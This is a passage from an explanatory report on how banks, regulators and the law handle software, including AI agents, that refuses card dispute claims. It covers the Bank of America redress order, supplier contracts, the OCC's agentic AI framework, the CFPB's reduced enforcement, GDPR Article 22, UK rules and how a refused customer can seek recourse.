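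Some victims will have moved or closed their accounts. Bank of America has to look for a current address before it sends a payment, and keep trying for 360 days if the letter comes back or nobody cashes the cheque. It also can't make customers give up any legal right in return for the money.

The hardest part of redress is deciding who was a victim. The CFPB's order excludes several groups, such as people whom the state has found ineligible for benefits. The bank says nobody can reliably separate the remaining honest cardholders from criminals. *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* (Perera, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the bank cited new evidence of benefit fraud and asked the court to break up the classes of customers suing it. The problem is real, but the bank made it worse by not investigating properly at the time. In October 2020 an investigator could have checked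 the cash machine's camera footage and phoned the customer. Six years later, the footage may no longer exist, and the customer may not remember where she was when the money was withdrawn.

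## Who is responsible and who supervises

If a bank uses a supplier's AI agent and the agent refuses a customer's valid $900 claim, the bank owes her the money. Someone at the bank has to find out what went wrong, and a public authority may ask the bank to explain. The supplier may also owe the bank compensation under their contract. Because people call all of these duties "accountability", it is easy to overestimate how much responsibility a bank sheds by buying software.

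### To the customer, inside the bank, and to a supervisor

In a card dispute, the bank that issued the card is liable to the customer for any refund due, because the laws on refunds and investigations apply to that bank. The customer has no contract with the supplier of the AI system and probably doesn't know its name.

The person responsible for the software inside the bank can approve it, restrict it or switch it off, and explains its results to the board. The head of disputes is a better choice for this role than the head of technology, because a wrong refusal doesn't look like a technical fault. In Britain, regulators can act against a senior manager personally if she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area.

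Accountability to a supervisor means that the bank must show a public authority how it makes decisions, and change that process if the authority requires it. A single wrong refusal that makes the bank liable for $900 will rarely interest a supervisor, but an untested filter may, even before any customer has lost money.

### What a contract with a supplier can shift

In the United States, the main principle is that a bank that uses an outside company has to meet its legal duties to the same extent as if it did the work itself. Three regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, established this in their 2023 *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*.

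| | Can a contract move it to the supplier? |
|---|---|
| Work of gathering evidence and talking to customers | Yes |
| Final cost of a mistake | Yes, up to any cap and what the supplier can afford |
| Duty to refund the customer | No |
| Duty to investigate before refusing | No |
| Duty to answer the bank's regulator | No, though the supplier can promise to hand over records |

Suppose a supplier's update makes its agent wrongly refuse 2,600 claims averaging $300. The bank owes its customers $780,000, regardless of how much it recovers from the supplier. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of $500,000, the bank bears the other $280,000. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the bank may bear the full $780,000.

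A contract can also limit what the agent may do. *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), advice from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the example of a customer service agent that may answer questions but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for claims. These limits protect the bank's money, but the agent could still tell a customer that she has no claim. For disputes, the contract should therefore also forbid the agent to refuse claims or discourage customers from making them.

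Other useful contract terms give the bank information. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) suggests terms on notice of changes, incident reports, audit rights and companies further down the supply chain. For disputes, notice of a new model version is probably the most valuable, because the bank can then test the new version on closed cases before it reaches customers. The agent's supplier often rents the model from a developer that has no contract with the bank, so the supplier has to promise to pass these notices on.

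On 11 September, federal regulators proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk management with something looser. The proposal would make examiners defer more to a bank's reasonable judgement and would not treat a subcontractor as a separate relationship for the bank to oversee, according to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would still be liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, as Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) points out. The 2023 guidance stays in effect until the regulators finish. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives 16 December as the new deadline for comments.

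Under the proposal, a supplier's credible promise to cover losses could lower the risk that a bank assigns to the relationship. This makes sense for the bank's finances, but the promise doesn't make the AI agent less likely to wrongly refuse a customer's dispute. A bank with a generous indemnity might check its agent less, and customers who were wrongly refused but never complained would bear the losses.

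Small banks may be unable to negotiate good terms with suppliers. National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that regulators accept that some risk will remain for this reason. It also describes a separate statement, issued a day later, that could lead to direct enforcement against the few companies that run community banks' core systems. Regulators can already penalise some suppliers, as they did Apple over the Apple Card. But they penalised Goldman too, so action against a supplier doesn't necessarily spare the bank.

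### The American guidance on models

On 17 April 2026, American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of statistical models with a shorter version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

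Whether the guidance covers a $900 refusal therefore depends on the software that produced it. The guidance covers a predictive model that gives the claim a 95% chance of being false, but not a rules engine that refuses the claim because it arrived on day 61, or a language-model agent that refuses it after reading the customer's explanation. It probably wouldn't have covered Bank of America's filter either.

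If one system combines all three, the guidance covers only the model's score, but Huyut's results suggest that a bank has to test the combination.

For a model that the guidance covers, good practice includes testing it before its first use, comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, and having independent experts with enough standing challenge it. If the model predicts which claims are false, the comparison requires the random investigations described earlier.

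Being outside the guidance makes limited practical difference, because the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and a bank that ignores it will not face criticism for that alone. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so a bank that considers only its own losses could overlook wrong refusals.

Banks still have other duties when they use the excluded software. Regulators can act against violations of law and unsafe practices, whatever software caused them, and they expect a bank's general risk management to cover its AI agents. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion the same way. The rules on suppliers and on disputes also apply in full.

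In April the regulators said they would ask banks and the public about AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said this request for information would come "in the near future". *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described it as planned on 9 July, and there is no sign that the regulators had issued it by early December. The FDIC has published a different request, about how it examines banks' computer systems, which is described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

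### The OCC's framework for AI agents

The OCC (2026) filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. It covers what the OCC now calls "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI, and is meant mostly for generative and agentic systems. (The OCC prepared the text with the help of such a system, and a person approved it.)

The OCC's main principle here is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, with less weight given to how sophisticated the software is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees write drafts.

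Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four risk tiers. Tier 4 covers tools under human control that have no access to customer or financial data, and tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money. An agent that refuses $900 claims on its own would seem to belong in tier 1, even though a refusal moves no money.

Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that examiners may consider whether an action is reversible, whether human reviewers have the time and authority to stop it, and how the bank would compensate customers after a failure. These are the right questions for disputes, but the framework creates no new duties and applies only to banks the OCC supervises. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that departing from the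 framework isn't in itself a ground for formal criticism, although an agent's mistake may still break a consumer protection law.

### How closely American supervisors are looking

Bank examiners are asking more about AI. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June, citing one unnamed source, that examiners discussed AI in every bank examination. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October examiners were asking how banks limit their AI agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how a bank can shut an agent down. The reported questions are mostly about security, lending and control of the agents, and none is specifically about refused disputes.

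The CFPB, which issued the orders against Bank of America, Apple, Goldman and Block, is much less active than it was. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (1 December 2026) that the CFPB closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases under its new priorities. It has since started one new case, down from between 8 and 56 per year previously. Its staff shrank by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026.

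The CFPB says it wants to reduce the burden on companies and stay within its legal powers. National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau's Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists the bureau's current priorities, which include mortgages, debt collection and fraudulent fees but not the handling of card disputes. The CFPB also prefers companies to repair harm voluntarily. In one such case, involving problems at the payments company Bilt, more than $250,000 went to over 2,000 customers without a long investigation.

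When a bank corrects its errors voluntarily, it can pay customers sooner, but less information becomes public. Much of what outsiders know about how Bank of America's filter and Block's templates worked comes from the CFPB's published orders. If the CFPB had settled those cases privately, another bank could have built the same filter without knowing what had happened with Bank of America's.

None of this changes the law, and a bank would be unwise to treat it as permission. Customers can still sue, states can still enforce some consumer laws, and a later CFPB could be stricter. The agency's future is also before the courts. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) reports a September ruling that the CFPB's acting director had unlawfully refused to request funding. A bank that automates refusals now should keep its records in case somebody examines those refusals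 several years later.

### Europe: the AI Act hardly covers disputes

The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Card disputes are not on the list. An AI agent that refuses a $900 claim is therefore probably not high-risk, but a bank that used AI to calculate a customer's credit score from the number of disputes she had filed would be subject to the strict duties.

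Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A separate rule requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. It applies to a bank's dispute agent whether or not the agent is high-risk, but it does not address wrong decisions.

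### Is refusing $900 a "significant" decision?

European data-protection law is more useful to a customer whose claim is refused. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It applies to rules engines, predictive models and language-model agents when they use personal data, as any dispute system does.

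A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when an employee is involved. In the SCHUFA case, a German credit agency calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a bank refused the loan. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, a model's score of 0.95 could itself be the decision if the dispute team refuses nearly every claim with such a score.

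It is debatable whether refusing a $900 refund has a legal effect. EU payment law entitles the customer to a refund of an unauthorised payment, and the refusal denies her that refund. European data-protection authorities give a similar example of a legal effect in their guidelines, the denial of a social benefit granted by law. The bank can answer that a wrong refusal leaves her right intact, since she can still go to court and win. This is formally correct, but the same argument would apply to a wrongly denied benefit, so it seems too broad.

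If the refusal has no legal effect, it counts only if it affects her in a similarly significant way. Under the guidelines, that depends on whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, and for how long. Losing $900 clearly does this to a customer with $1,000 in her account and rent due, but it may not to one with $50,000. The bank would have to look into each customer's finances to tell them apart, and even then it might not know about the rent, so it is safer to treat every refusal of that size as significant. A $15 refusal probably isn't significant, but it would still count if the argument about legal effect succeeds, because that argument doesn't depend on the amount.

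So Article 22 probably covers the $900 refusal, although no court seems to have decided this for a card claim. If it does, the bank needs one of three justifications. It could show that automation is necessary for its contract with the customer, which is difficult if its employees could decide the claim. It could get her explicit consent, but she must be free to refuse. Or it could rely on a law that authorises such decisions, but PSD2 doesn't expressly do so. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can demand that a person reconsider the decision.

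An automatic payment raises few of these problems, because a customer who gets her $900 back has little reason to object. European law, like American law, is therefore stricter about automatic refusals than automatic payments, though for different reasons.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A British bank no longer needs one of the three special justifications for most automated decisions with significant effects. It must tell the customer about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and give her access to a person who can intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A disputed payment to a clinic could reveal such data, so a bank might reasonably send those claims to an employee.

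The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". If an employee approved 200 refusals without opening them, those refusals would therefore still count as solely automated.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of British banks, has its own statement on model risk, SS1/23. The statement has been in force since May 2024 and applies only to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital, which excludes many smaller banks. Its definition of a model is broader than the American one because it covers models whose outputs aren't numbers. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex fixed rules that have a material effect on business decisions.

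| Software that refuses the claim | American model guidance (SR 26-2) | British model principles (SS1/23) | Automated-decision rules in the EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules engine | Usually excluded | Not a model, but the bank should consider similar controls if the rules are complex and important | Apply if the refusal is significant |
| Predictive model | Covered | Covered | Apply if the refusal is significant |
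| Language-model agent | Excluded | Appears to be covered | Apply if the refusal is significant |

### What a refused customer needs

Suppose software refuses a customer's $900 claim about a cash withdrawal because the thief used the right PIN. A customer like her has effective recourse if she learns of the refusal, gets reasons she can respond to, can reach a person able to change the result, and can take the case to an independent body outside the bank.

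A customer has not been properly notified if the chat ends with "your request is complete". She has to know that her request was refused and that she can contest the decision.

Reasons for a refusal are useful to a customer if she can respond to them. If the bank writes that somebody withdrew the money with her PIN at 14:10 on 3 March, she can answer that she was in hospital that afternoon, but she has nothing to answer if it writes only that her claim "did not meet our criteria". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result, which would work well in a refusal letter.

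The person she reaches must be able to check the hospital record, ask for the camera footage and reverse the refusal. An employee who can only resubmit the claim to the same agent gives her no recourse. Her options for going to an outside body depend on where she lives.

| | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the bank | Written explanation, and documents on request | Reply to a payment complaint, normally within 15 business days | Reply to a payment complaint, normally within 15 business days |
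| Right to a person who can intervene | No general federal right | Usually, if Article 22 applies | Yes, if the automated decision is significant |
| Outside body | Regulators' complaint services, state authorities | Out-of-court schemes, which vary by country | Financial Ombudsman Service |
| Can that body order a refund? | Rarely in an individual dispute | Depends on the scheme | Yes, and the decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it |

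British customers have the best outside recourse of the three groups. The ombudsman is free, and the customer normally has six months after the bank's final answer to use it. The United States has no general equivalent for bank customers. Money Talks News' *Trump's CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions* (2026) recommends complaining to the bank's own regulator, to the state attorney general and to the CFPB, whose complaint service still works. That service now requires a verified email address and mobile phone number, which is an obstacle for someone whose phone disappeared with her card. These complaints can make a bank review its decision. If it still refuses, she may have to sue, normally within a year, and many people won't do that for $900.

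Even a good appeals process misses many people. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 customers, and 80% of them read the letter properly. Half of those contest the refusal, half of those reach a person with authority, and that person corrects 80% of the cases. Only 16 customers get their money back. Even with a perfect reviewer, only 20 would. The bank could help more people by checking some refusals without waiting for a complaint.

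Banks should also count how often their staff reverse a contested refusal, although this figure is as ambiguous as a reviewer's approval rate. How often an ombudsman overturns a bank's final answers is better evidence, because the ombudsman has no reason to defend the software.

### Rules for AI or existing duties

American bank regulators mostly prefer to rely on existing duties. The OCC tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and the regulators left agents out of the model guidance on the grounds that the technology changes too fast. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* accepts that reasoning but argues that banks still have to govern their agents. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how banks treat customers, has also said it doesn't plan special rules for AI.

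The case for this position is fairly strong in card disputes. The law already requires a reasonable investigation, and a customer who loses $900 doesn't care whether a language model or an if-then rule was responsible. Rules written only for AI could also miss the software that has done the most documented harm, the fixed filter used by Bank of America. And a rule about today's agents may be out of date by the time it takes effect, which the EU's delays have made worse.

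The EU's legislators took the opposite position for uses they consider high-risk. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators in January 2026 for waiting to see what happens, and asked for practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), another opinion article, complains that American bankers have to work out for themselves how to deal with agentic AI.

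The best argument for specific duties is that existing duties mostly take effect after the harm. A bank can't tell from a duty to investigate reasonably how many times to test an agent, whether to test again when the developer changes the model, or how long to keep the agent's instructions. A careless bank may not work these things out, and the CFPB starts so few cases that it may be years before anybody notices. Specific duties also give an examiner something to check before customers lose money.

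The AI Act is the most detailed AI law in the places discussed here, but it places almost no duties on a bank whose agent wrongly refuses a card claim. The European and British rules on automated decisions protect the customer more, although their first version predates language-model agents. They apply because of the decision's effect on the customer, so a bank can't avoid them by replacing its agent with a simpler program.

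The most useful new rule for disputes would probably follow the same approach. It could require any bank that refuses claims automatically to test the system on closed cases, keep the records needed to reconstruct each refusal, and let the customer reach a person with the power to reverse it. This would add little work for banks that already investigate properly, and the main cost would fall on those that refuse claims cheaply because nobody checks.
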